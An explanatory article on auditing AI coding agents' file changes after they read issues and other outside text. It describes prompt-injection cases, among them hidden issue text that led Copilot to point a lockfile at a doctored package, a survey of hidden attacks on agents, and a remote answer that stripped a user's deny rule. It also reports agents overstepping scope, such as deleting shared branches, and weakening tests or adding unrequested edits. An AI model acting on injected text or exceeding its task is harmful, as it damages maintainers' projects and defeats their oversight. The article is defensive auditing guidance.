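# Auditing an AI coding agent's file changes after it has read outside content

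## How outside text can change what an agent does to files

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a software task, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or writing documentation. Much of this work happens on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects and keeps each project's files in a repository. People report bugs or request features by opening an issue, and they propose changes by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or reject. On a public project, strangers can open issues too, so an agent working on the project reads text by people its user has never met. That text can influence which files the agent changes and what it puts in them.

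Auditing an agent's file changes means comparing them with the user's task, finding the changes the task does not explain, and working out where those came from.

### From the request to the diff

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness carries out the model's tool calls and enforces its permissions. When the user types a request, the harness adds it to the prompt, a longer text that already contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and any standing instructions the user has saved. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

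The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added the file the user asked for. He points out that the main output of such an agent is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. Nothing in the loop he describes compares the final message with the edited files.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the same loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. An agent told to fix some failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The user in this example names no files. The agent decides which files to change based on what it reads as it works, so an auditor has no ready-made list to compare the changes with. Someone has to work out the expected set, meaning the files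 that the task gives a reason to change, from a request that may be one sentence long.

The auditor does have the diff, the line-by-line difference between the files before and after the agent worked. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can take its task from an issue. GitHub says the agent researches the repository, makes a plan and edits files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. The user can then read the diff and open a pull request. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and GitHub requires a person to review and merge the drafts it creates, so much depends on how that person reads the diff.

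### Why an issue can act as an instruction

Each item in Codex's starting prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System instructions should get the most weight, followed by the developer's and then the user's. Codex adds tool output to the same prompt as it works. Claude Code also keeps the conversation, file contents, command output and the project's standing instructions in one context window, the text that the model works from. If the agent opens an issue, a web page or a README (a project's introductory file), that text enters the context window too.

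The roles guide the model but do not isolate any of the text it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data is never executed. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He expects that marking outside text as data and training a model to prefer its instructions will each make attacks harder, but he doubts that anyone will ever rule them out.

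External content is text that the agent reads but the user did not write. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in external content so that an agent that reads it will act on them. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes the trust boundaries around an AI coding agent. The agent sits between the developer, who gives it permissions often as broad as their own, and content from the repository and the wider network, such as issues, pull requests, comments, READMEs, release notes for other people's packages, error traces and web pages. Text written by a stranger can therefore lead the agent to edit a file or run a command with the developer's authority. Further boundaries separate the agent from the company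 that runs the model, the servers that supply it with extra tools, and the automated build system, which may hold an organisation's secrets.

OWASP's advice, which follows from the drawing, is that developers should review an agent's output for unexpected changes after it has processed any external content, and audit its actions after it has read material from outside contributors or public repositories. This advice is sound but limited, because it can be hard to judge which changes are "unexpected", as a demonstration from August 2025 shows.

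### A translation request and a lockfile

In *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it built a small web application, put it on GitHub and attacked it through an issue. The issue asked for the application to support Spanish and French. It also contained text that GitHub's page did not display to a maintainer but that Copilot's agent received in full. In this scenario, the maintainer only has to assign the issue to Copilot, which is an ordinary thing to do.

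Copilot opened a pull request that added the two languages but also changed uv.lock. This is a lockfile, which a package manager uses to record the exact version and download address of every outside package a project depends on. In the altered file, one address for a legitimate package led to a doctored copy. If a real maintainer had merged the pull request and put the new version online, the attacker could have run commands on the server.

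Trail of Bits chose the task so that a reviewer might pass over the change to uv.lock. Adding languages plausibly calls for a new package, which would change the lockfile, so uv.lock looks right in the diff. The firm adds that programmers rarely review lockfiles and even more rarely read the individual addresses inside them, but it offers this as common knowledge and did not test any reviewers.

The simplest kind of audit, which only compares file names, would have missed the harmful change. If a reviewer had listed in advance the files that the translation work should touch, the list would have included the lockfile, and everything harmful was in one line of that file.

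It is still a single demonstration by skilled people on their own application, with no count of how often it worked. GitHub says it filters hidden characters before passing users' text to the agent. Its example is HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that the page does not display. But Trail of Bits found in 2025 that GitHub already removed HTML comments, and put its own text elsewhere. GitHub's example therefore does not show whether the same issue would work today.

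Such attacks occur outside demonstrations, though they seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 instances. Most were harmless, typically notes that projects had left for their own agents, but 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, sixteen to put the agent to work on a side job, and eight to forge the verdict of an agent that sorts or reviews submissions. The attacks were not usually meant to change a project's code. One exception was a feature request for a small chat bot whose owner has a coding agent implement such requests. Its hidden text asked the agent to build a secret advantage for the requester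 into the new feature.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks offline, with dummy tools, against five models. The smallest model carried out 8 of the 43 attacks, wholly or in part, and the other four carried out none. These figures do not predict success rates in practice, because each model gave only one response per attack and the set-up only approximated the real projects. The count of attacks is a lower bound, since it leaves out visible instructions and anything in code, commit messages or agents' instruction files. The "one in 3.3 million" figure is not the risk to any particular project, because 19 of the attacks went to repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Even so, an auditor who finds an unexplained edit has reason to consider ordinary explanations as well as an attack.

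### Four causes and one symptom

Anthropic sorted those explanations when it built a mode of Claude Code in which a second model, instead of the user, approves the riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness. The agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would have approved. In one example, adapted from the company's log of incidents, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server.
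- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as one that exists only for tests.
- Prompt injection. Instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output turn the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Suppose an agent adds a line to a project's build configuration that switches off a security check. An overeager agent might do this because the check was failing and blocking the user's task. A mistaken agent might think the configuration is a private copy. An injected instruction might have asked for exactly this line, or a misaligned model might have reasons that nobody wrote down. The diff is identical in all four cases because it records only the change to the file, not the reason for it.

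Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action, whatever caused it. If a user never authorised sending passwords to an outside address, it hardly matters what prompted the attempt. This seems right when a reviewer is first deciding whether to keep a change, but it helps less afterwards. A maintainer who has rejected a bad edit may still need to know its cause, because different causes call for different remedies, such as removing a poisoned issue before another agent reads it, tightening a permission, or writing clearer requests. In the lockfile case, the cause also matters to the decision about whether to keep the change. The changed address looked routine in the diff, and the best reason to distrust it would have been knowing that it came from a stranger's hidden text.

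It therefore helps to use the term "out-of-scope edit" for any change that was neither requested in the task nor needed to complete it, whatever its cause.

### An example: the time-zone bug

For example, someone might open an issue reporting that a project's software shows the wrong date to users in some time zones. A maintainer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the issue and the code, then returns a diff that covers five files.

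| File | What it does | A harmless reason to change it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/dates.py | Handles dates in the program | The bug is here | The fix includes something extra |
| tests/test_dates.py | Tests that code automatically | A new test covers the bug | An old test has gone, or now checks less |
| The lockfile | Fixes the versions and download addresses of outside packages | The repair needs newer time-zone data | An address leads to a doctored package |
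| A CI workflow | Lists commands that the build system runs by itself when the code changes | The new test needs a time-zone setting | A new command has access to the project's secrets |
| AGENTS.md | Gives standing instructions to coding agents | A note on how the project stores dates | An instruction that will steer later sessions |

The first two files belong in the expected set however the request is read. The lockfile is arguable. The workflow and AGENTS.md have no obvious connection to a date bug, and OWASP counts both among the files that deserve special scrutiny. An issue's text affects an agent that happens to read the issue, but an agent may load AGENTS.md at the start of every session and treat it as the project's own instructions. An edit to AGENTS.md can therefore turn a stranger's sentence into a lasting instruction, and its position in the file won't show where it came from.

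A check is any procedure that flags some changes, meaning it sends them to a person for a decision, and lets the rest pass. Three numbers describe how well a check performs, and we can define them using the five files. Suppose the workflow edit and the AGENTS.md edit are harmful and the other three are fine.

Recall is the share of harmful changes that the check flags. If a check flags the lockfile, the workflow and AGENTS.md but not the two date files, it catches both harmful edits, so its recall is 2 out of 2, or 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that the check flags, here 1 out of 3, because it flags the lockfile. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, here 2 out of 3. A narrower check that flags only workflows would have 100% precision and no false positives on this diff, but only 50% recall. Some authors prefer the false negative rate,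 which is one minus recall. In practice, false positives and false negatives trade off against each other, as Anthropic notes of its own classifier.

Two harmful changes out of five is a far higher share than any real project is likely to see, and precision depends heavily on that share. Write p for the share of changes that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = R × p / (R × p + F × (1 − p)).

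If one change in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 changes include 100 harmful ones. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of those, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless changes. Its precision is about 8%, so someone reviewing the flags will see roughly eleven harmless changes for every harmful one.

### Who or what should do the checking

People who work on this problem disagree about where to put the check, and there are five main views. Some want a person to approve each change, such as the edit to the workflow file, before the agent makes it. Others would let the agent finish, then compare the whole diff with the task and check how each of the five files relates to the date bug. A third group prefers fixed rules that require explicit approval for any edit to certain files, such as workflows and AGENTS.md, however good the reason for the edit looks. A fourth would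 have a second model judge each edit against the user's request, since it can do this faster than a person and at any hour. A fifth would trace each change to the text that caused it, so that a lockfile line that originated in a stranger's issue is treated differently from one that originated in the maintainer's request.

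## The view that a person should approve each change before it happens

One argument for asking a person is that they know things the request leaves out. Someone who types "fix the date bug" may also know that another team owns the build workflow, or that the project has frozen its packages until the next release. A fixed rule or a second model lacks this information. The person also sees the change before it takes effect, which matters most when nobody could reverse or even detect it later. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code that the agent hands over. A person's judgement also doesn't depend on another language model, which the same outside content might mislead.

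Developers report catching out-of-scope edits by watching the agent. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 51% said it had changed more than they asked for, and 35% said it was about to modify files it should not touch. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. A request to edit the CI workflow during a date fix falls into both categories.

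### What a permission prompt shows

Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to putting this view fully into practice. Anthropic says it requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Newer versions start in auto mode, so a user who wants to approve each action has to choose Manual mode. Even in Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files without approval, so the user gets no prompt when it opens a README with hidden instructions, only when it tries to act on them.

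For a shell command, the prompt contains a short description, the command and a question whether to proceed. Anthropic's example has the description "Run the test suite" above the command npm test. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. If the user adds a comment to a refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on. Without a comment, the agent normally stops.

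The user can review a file edit before the harness writes it to disk. A shell prompt is less informative because it shows the command but not its effect on the files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval. All the reports involve damage, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented it.

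The difference matters for the lockfile in the time-zone example. If the agent edits the lockfile directly, the user can read the new download address before approving it. If the agent runs a package manager that rewrites the file, the user sees a short install command and approves the new address without seeing it. Other agents have such weaknesses too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

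### How approvals become standing rules

Claude Code's approval prompt offers a "don't ask again" option so that people don't have to keep approving the same action. For file edits, the choice lasts until the session ends, according to Anthropic's documentation. For a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to all later sessions in the same repository. This rule can be broader than the command the person approved. Choosing the option for npm test, for example, saves a rule for "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. If the agent has joined several commands together, Anthropic says, one approval can save up to five rules.

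A rule that approves a command in advance matches the command's text, not its effect. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its tests. If an agent later edits that configuration, the rule approves the new behaviour too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% let an interpreter such as Python run anything, which is nearly the same permission. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. People in those sessions see almost no prompts, so reading them carefully makes little difference.

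Salerno and colleagues warn tool builders not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since the user may only be tired. If the tool saves that approval as a rule, the rule will also apply to later changes.

### When an answer removes a rule

An answer to an approval prompt can also remove a user's restrictions. People who leave long sessions running sometimes let a security plugin, a team's approval service or a phone app answer the prompts. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that in Claude Code such an answer can include changes to the user's permission rules.

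In their demonstration, a rule in the user's settings barred the agent from reading the project's secrets file. A remote service approved a harmless, unrelated command, and its answer also removed the rule. Claude Code saved the change, and the agent read the secrets in that session and the next. This happened in all six runs on every answer route they tried. The same approval without the rule change never exposed the file.

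Anthropic documents that an answer cannot override a deny rule, which is a rule that forbids an action. Claude Code did check each action against the rules in force, but by then the rules had changed. Fei and colleagues prove what a safe harness would have to require. Let M(R) be the set of actions that the rules R refuse, and let u(R) be the rules after an update u. If the harness keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it can safely accept the update only if

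M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R),

meaning that everything refused before is still refused afterwards. If it does record authorship, it can let each party withdraw its own restrictions and no one else's. Claude Code stores no author with a rule. A deletion by a remote service leaves the same record as an edit by the user, so an auditor who reads the settings later cannot tell them apart.

In some agents, the user's own answers can have a similar effect. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, answering "always" when asked to approve one git command can save permission for all of them. That permission can override the user's own rule against pushing code to a server, depending on the two rules' priorities. Fei and colleagues compared thirteen permission designs across ten agent systems. Seven failed to preserve the user's restrictions, and Codex's design preserved them in its permission check but not in its sandbox,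 which limits what a running command can reach.

The attack on Claude Code works only if the attacker controls something that the user trusts to answer prompts. A poisoned issue would not be enough, and Fei and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model. Only 2 of the 2,227 plugins they examined send rule changes, but 5 of the 70 remote-answering tools they inspected pass such changes on, including Anthropic's Remote Control. Until harnesses change, Fei and colleagues advise users to keep deny rules in settings that only an administrator controls, because no answer to a prompt can alter those.

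### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence. If one proposed action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users who refuse 3% turn down thirty in a thousand, presumably often because they want the work done differently. To know whether approval protects anyone, we need to know what people do when a request is harmful.

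In surveys, many people say they approve agents' actions without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and people may well overstate how careful they are.

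### The dangerous command that most testers approved

Anthropic tested behaviour directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

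The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command. The other two cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

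Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. But fatigue cannot be the main cause of the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have differed in other ways.

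The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to a maintainer at work. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, so the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful. The study gives recall for the testers and the classifier, but we can't calculate precision because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they blocked.

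The study's biggest limitation for auditing file changes is that it tested commands rather than file edits. People might judge edits better because they can read the proposed lines instead of having to work out what a command will do. But they might also miss more, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while the danger in an edit such as a changed address in a lockfile is harder to see.

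People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving things like messages, payments and private data. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, some had a model review them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Those who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excess actions than those who wrote rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan's counts imply that the rule-writers blocked about 40%, so those who approved each action blocked roughly 60%. The model blocked slightly fewer than they did, but the difference was too small to mean much.

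The rarity of bad requests probably explains much of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw seven bad requests out of 18, while Anthropic's testers saw only one, sometimes after dozens of routine prompts. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a maintainer's day is surely closer to what Anthropic's testers experienced.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users choose their own mode, perhaps differently for risky work, so the mode may not explain the difference.

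### Fewer and larger decisions

A defender of approval can accept all this and still argue, more narrowly, that people should approve changes by hand where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic agrees, and still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its documentation also warns against using auto mode to replace review on sensitive operations. In the time-zone example, the maintainer might then get only two prompts, for the workflow and AGENTS.md, and may read both.

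High stakes alone do not make people careful, though. The 65 respondents in Wu and colleagues' study who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. Respondents who inspect diffs were more careful with several types, including changes to build and deployment configuration. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to approval prompts that show the changed lines.

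Anthropic's figures on plans suggest that approval is more useful for larger decisions. In plan mode, the agent researches the task and proposes changes, which the user approves, rejects or rewrites before editing starts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. If a plan for the date bug mentioned the CI workflow, the maintainer could easily object.

The 39% is not a detection rate, because many rejections may be requests for a better design. Users can edit a plan themselves, but those who want the agent to revise it choose "No, keep planning". Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more attention. Yan's rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved more of the excess actions.

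Approving a plan also protects the user less than it seems to. The agent may read a poisoned page after the user has approved the plan, and one of the approval options switches the session to auto mode. A plan also would not have exposed the doctored lockfile in the Trail of Bits demonstration, because a sensible plan could have listed that file. The better argument for plans is that they can record, before the agent changes anything, which files it is expected to change.

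## The view that the finished diff should be compared with the task

Supporters of checking at the end let the agent finish, then compare everything it changed with the task. A list of the files the agent should change is useful for this comparison even if nobody watched the agent work. Supporters rely on version control, software that stores earlier versions of a project. Most projects use Git, in which a developer saves changes as a commit and can later return any file in it to an earlier state. A bad edit that nobody has merged or run therefore does little damage, although some edits take effect before anyone reviews them. The reviewer also reads the result once instead of answering dozens of prompts.

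A reviewer reading the whole diff can also notice problems that are hard to see one step at a time. Suppose an agent loosens a test early in a session and, twenty steps later, removes the error handling that the test used to cover. A user might approve either edit at a permission prompt, but a reviewer who sees them together will probably ask whether the first edit kept the test from failing after the second. The diff also includes files that the agent changed by running a command. If an install command rewrote the lockfile, the reviewer sees the new lines, whereas the prompt showed only the command.

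Temporary edits rarely appear in the finished diff. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) traced unneeded code in agents' finished patches back to the steps that wrote it. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, and scratch scripts and debug prints almost never remained in the final patch. Someone approving each step would have had to judge many edits that the agent later discarded.

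### From two snapshots to an expected set

The comparison needs a snapshot of the project from before the agent starts. A Git commit covers most of the project but can miss the user's own unfinished work, which would later look like the agent's, and any files Git is set to ignore, such as local settings. If the agent has permission to write to folders outside the repository, the snapshot has to cover those too.

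A second snapshot, taken when the agent stops, shows which files were created, changed, deleted or renamed, and which have new permissions, such as a script that anyone can now run. The list of changes should come from the snapshots, not from the agent's log of its edits, because the log can be incomplete. Goel and colleagues tried to trace every block of the patches to a recorded file-editing step. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, 311 of 932 patches had at least one block they could not trace.

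Next comes the expected set. It begins with the files that the request names. A request like "fix the date bug" names none, so the auditor has to find the code that produces the wrong date, for instance by searching for the function that formats it. Taking the answer from the diff would defeat the purpose, since anything the agent changed would then count as expected. To these starting files the auditor adds three groups:

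- code that imports them, because a changed function may force changes wherever the program uses it;
- their tests;
- files that usually changed with them in past commits.

Some necessary edits will still fall outside the list, such as a new file holding a helper function. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) offers a workable rule for these. It labels an edit outside the target functions as extra unless the new code mechanically requires it, as with an import, a helper or a type definition. Under this rule, a new file is acceptable if it holds a helper that the fix calls, even though nobody could have listed the file's name in advance.

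If D is the set of changed files and E is the set expected to change, the auditor subtracts E from D, and every file left over needs an explanation. Subtracting D from E is also useful, because a file in E but not in D might be a test that the agent should have updated but didn't.

The last step is to compare the diff with the task one hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) at a time. For each hunk, the auditor asks which part of the request would fail without it. The auditor starts with the hunks in leftover files but asks the same question about those in expected files, because the doctored address in the Trail of Bits demonstration was in a file that was expected to change.

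### Files that change together

The idea of learning from past commits which files belong together is more than twenty years old. Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, built a tool called ROSE on the model of a bookshop's "customers who bought this also bought" list. It uses two measures. The support count of the rule "if A changes, B changes" is the number of past commits that changed both. Its confidence is the share of A's changes that also changed B:

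confidence(A → B) = commits that changed both A and B ÷ commits that changed A.

Suppose src/dates.py, from the time-zone example, has changed in 20 past commits. The other four files might then have this record:

| File | Support count with src/dates.py | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| tests/test_dates.py | 16 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| The lockfile | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| The CI workflow | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
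| AGENTS.md | 0 | 0/20 = 0 |

In one example, Zimmermann and colleagues require a support count of at least 3 and a confidence of at least 0.4. With those thresholds, only the test file enters the expected set. The lockfile has just enough support, but its confidence is far too low.

Confidence depends on the direction of the rule. In the code of Eclipse, a programming environment, Zimmermann and colleagues found a settings page that had changed 40 times and a properties file that had changed 69 times, 20 of them together. The confidence is 0.50 from the page to the properties file but only 0.29 the other way. Confidence also depends on whether the tool tracks whole files or the parts inside them. A file-level audit would miss a much stronger link between the properties file and one field inside the settings page. That field had changed 11 times, 10 of them with the properties file, for a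 confidence of 0.91.

ROSE warned programmers who were about to commit a change that they might have forgotten a related one, which is a different purpose from an audit. Its top three suggestions included a correct location more than 70% of the time on the histories of eight open-source projects. In an earlier version of the study, Zimmermann and colleagues report that, after one initial change, the tool correctly predicted 26% of the further files to be changed. The second figure matters more to an auditor. It implies that an expected set built from history alone would leave out most of the files that have a good reason to change, and the auditor would have to clear them all by hand, so history works better as one source among several.

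Co-change history can also make an unrelated edit look expected. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) points out that dependencies between files shift over a project's life, so early commits can become noise. ROSE ignored any change that touched more than 30 items, because in the version control system of the time these were often merges of a whole branch. Coding agents may also distort the history. If maintainers have merged many agent pull requests that changed the lockfile for no reason, the lockfile's confidence score rises, and the next needless edit to it looks normal.

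Other researchers have searched the same histories for commits that look wrong in themselves. Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalicious*, used only commit logs and repository metadata to identify anomalous and potentially malicious commits. Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on 80,000 commits from GitHub projects and tested it on 20,000 more, with real backdoors as the targets. Their detector, which uses graphs of how people collaborate, outperformed the earlier detectors they compared it with. According to *Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories*, rule-based and basic statistical approaches quickly go out of date or produce many false positives.

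These detectors seem better suited to catching a suspicious contributor than a misled agent. When a stranger's issue leads the agent to make an edit, the edit appears under the agent's or user's account during ordinary work, so the metadata may look fine. The detectors also use the history but not the user's request. A change to the build workflow that would be normal in a commit about builds is odd in a fix for dates, and the auditor needs the request to know which task the agent was given.

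### Why a stranger's issue cannot widen the task

In the time-zone example, the maintainer asks the agent to fix the bug described in an issue that a stranger wrote. The auditor needs the stranger's description of which page shows the wrong date and in which time zones, because without it nobody could find the code at fault. But if the stranger also wrote that the build workflow needs a new setting, the auditor should not add the workflow to the expected set for that reason.

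If an issue could authorize file changes, someone who wanted a harmful edit could write the permission for it. OWASP advises developers to treat every issue, pull request and comment as untrusted input when an agent processes it. An auditor can therefore use an issue as evidence about the bug, but authority to change a file comes from the maintainer. The auditor can still expect changes to a file that the issue mentions if the code, the tests or the project's history give an independent reason to change it.

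The rule applies inside files too. In the chat-bot request that Nakibly and Babo found, the secret advantage was to go inside the requested feature. If the full text of that request defined the task, the advantage would count as part of the task. The auditor should compare the hunks with the maintainer's understanding of the request, ideally as the maintainer wrote it down in a sentence or two before the agent started.

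Ignoring a bug reporter's suggestion about which file to change does little harm, even though people who report bugs often know exactly which file is wrong, sometimes better than the maintainer does. At worst, the audit flags a correct edit and the maintainer spends a minute clearing it.

The rule still leaves the stranger some influence, because whoever describes the problem shapes what a sensible solution looks like. The translation request in the Trail of Bits demonstration had this effect.

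### The five files compared

The date fix illustrates this comparison. The maintainer's own request is that dates should appear correctly in every user's time zone. The hunks below are invented, but an agent might plausibly write any of them.

| File | Reason to expect a change | What the hunks contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/dates.py | It produces the wrong date | A conversion to the user's time zone, and an import that the conversion uses | Keep |
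| tests/test_dates.py | It tests that code, with a confidence of 0.80 | One new test using a date from the issue; the old tests are intact | Keep |
| The lockfile | None from the request, the code or the history | A new version, address and checksum for the time-zone data package | Flag, then keep |
| The CI workflow | None | A time-zone setting, and a command that downloads a script and runs it | Flag and reject |
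| AGENTS.md | None | A note on how the project stores dates, and an instruction that has nothing to do with dates | Flag and reject |

The first hunk in src/dates.py does what the maintainer asked. The second adds the import that the conversion needs to run. The new test covers the reported bug, and the auditor can confirm this by running it against the old code, where it should fail.

The lockfile takes more work to check. The maintainer restores the old version and runs the new test, which fails, so the repair depends on newer time-zone data. That explains why the file changed, but it doesn't show that the new lines are safe. The maintainer therefore replaces the agent's lockfile with a fresh one that the package manager generates from the project's usual source. If the two match, the agent's version was fine. This step would probably have exposed the doctored address in the Trail of Bits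 case, if the maintainer had thought to do it.

In the workflow file, the time-zone setting has a plausible purpose, but the fix works without it because the new test can set its own time zone. The download command has nothing to do with dates. Rejecting the whole file is simpler than keeping only the time-zone setting. The maintainer can reject the changes to AGENTS.md for a similar reason. The note on date storage may be a good idea, and the maintainer can add it separately, but the other line would instruct every later agent on the project. Nobody asked for that line, so the maintainer should also look for its source in what the agent read.

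### How often agents make edits the task does not need

Much of what is out of scope in this example can be identified from the file names, but real out-of-scope edits are often mixed into the fix itself. Goel and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, and the rest from DeepSWE. They divided each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

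This method mechanically checks what would fail without each hunk. By this measure, agents do not over-edit more than people do. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for the human developers who originally fixed the same problems. On DeepSWE, the figures were about 20% and 21%.

This measure overcounts unneeded blocks, though, because tests never cover everything a developer wants, so Goel and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, they also tried a stricter standard that counts a block as needed if undoing it makes the program behave differently from the developer's fix. Under that standard the comparison reverses, and agents do 4.5 percentage points worse than developers, partly because the developers' own patches set the standard.

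On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found that the median model of the 18 changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Of the extra edits, 61% were to tests, 13% to documentation and 21% to code. On DeepSWE, 58% were to code. More than four in five agent patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file, so most jobs would be flagged if the expected set left out tests. Many of these tests are useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

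The unneeded code is harder to accept. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the ones in the task. Most of these blocks were also close to the legitimate fix, with only 43% outside every function that the developer had changed. Suppose src/dates.py had a third hunk that replaced an unreadable date with today's date instead of reporting an error. Comparing file names would not reveal it, and neither would comparing function names if the hunk was in the function with the bug.

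The amount of unneeded code varies a good deal by model, and a maintainer can't infer it from an agent's success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 81%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

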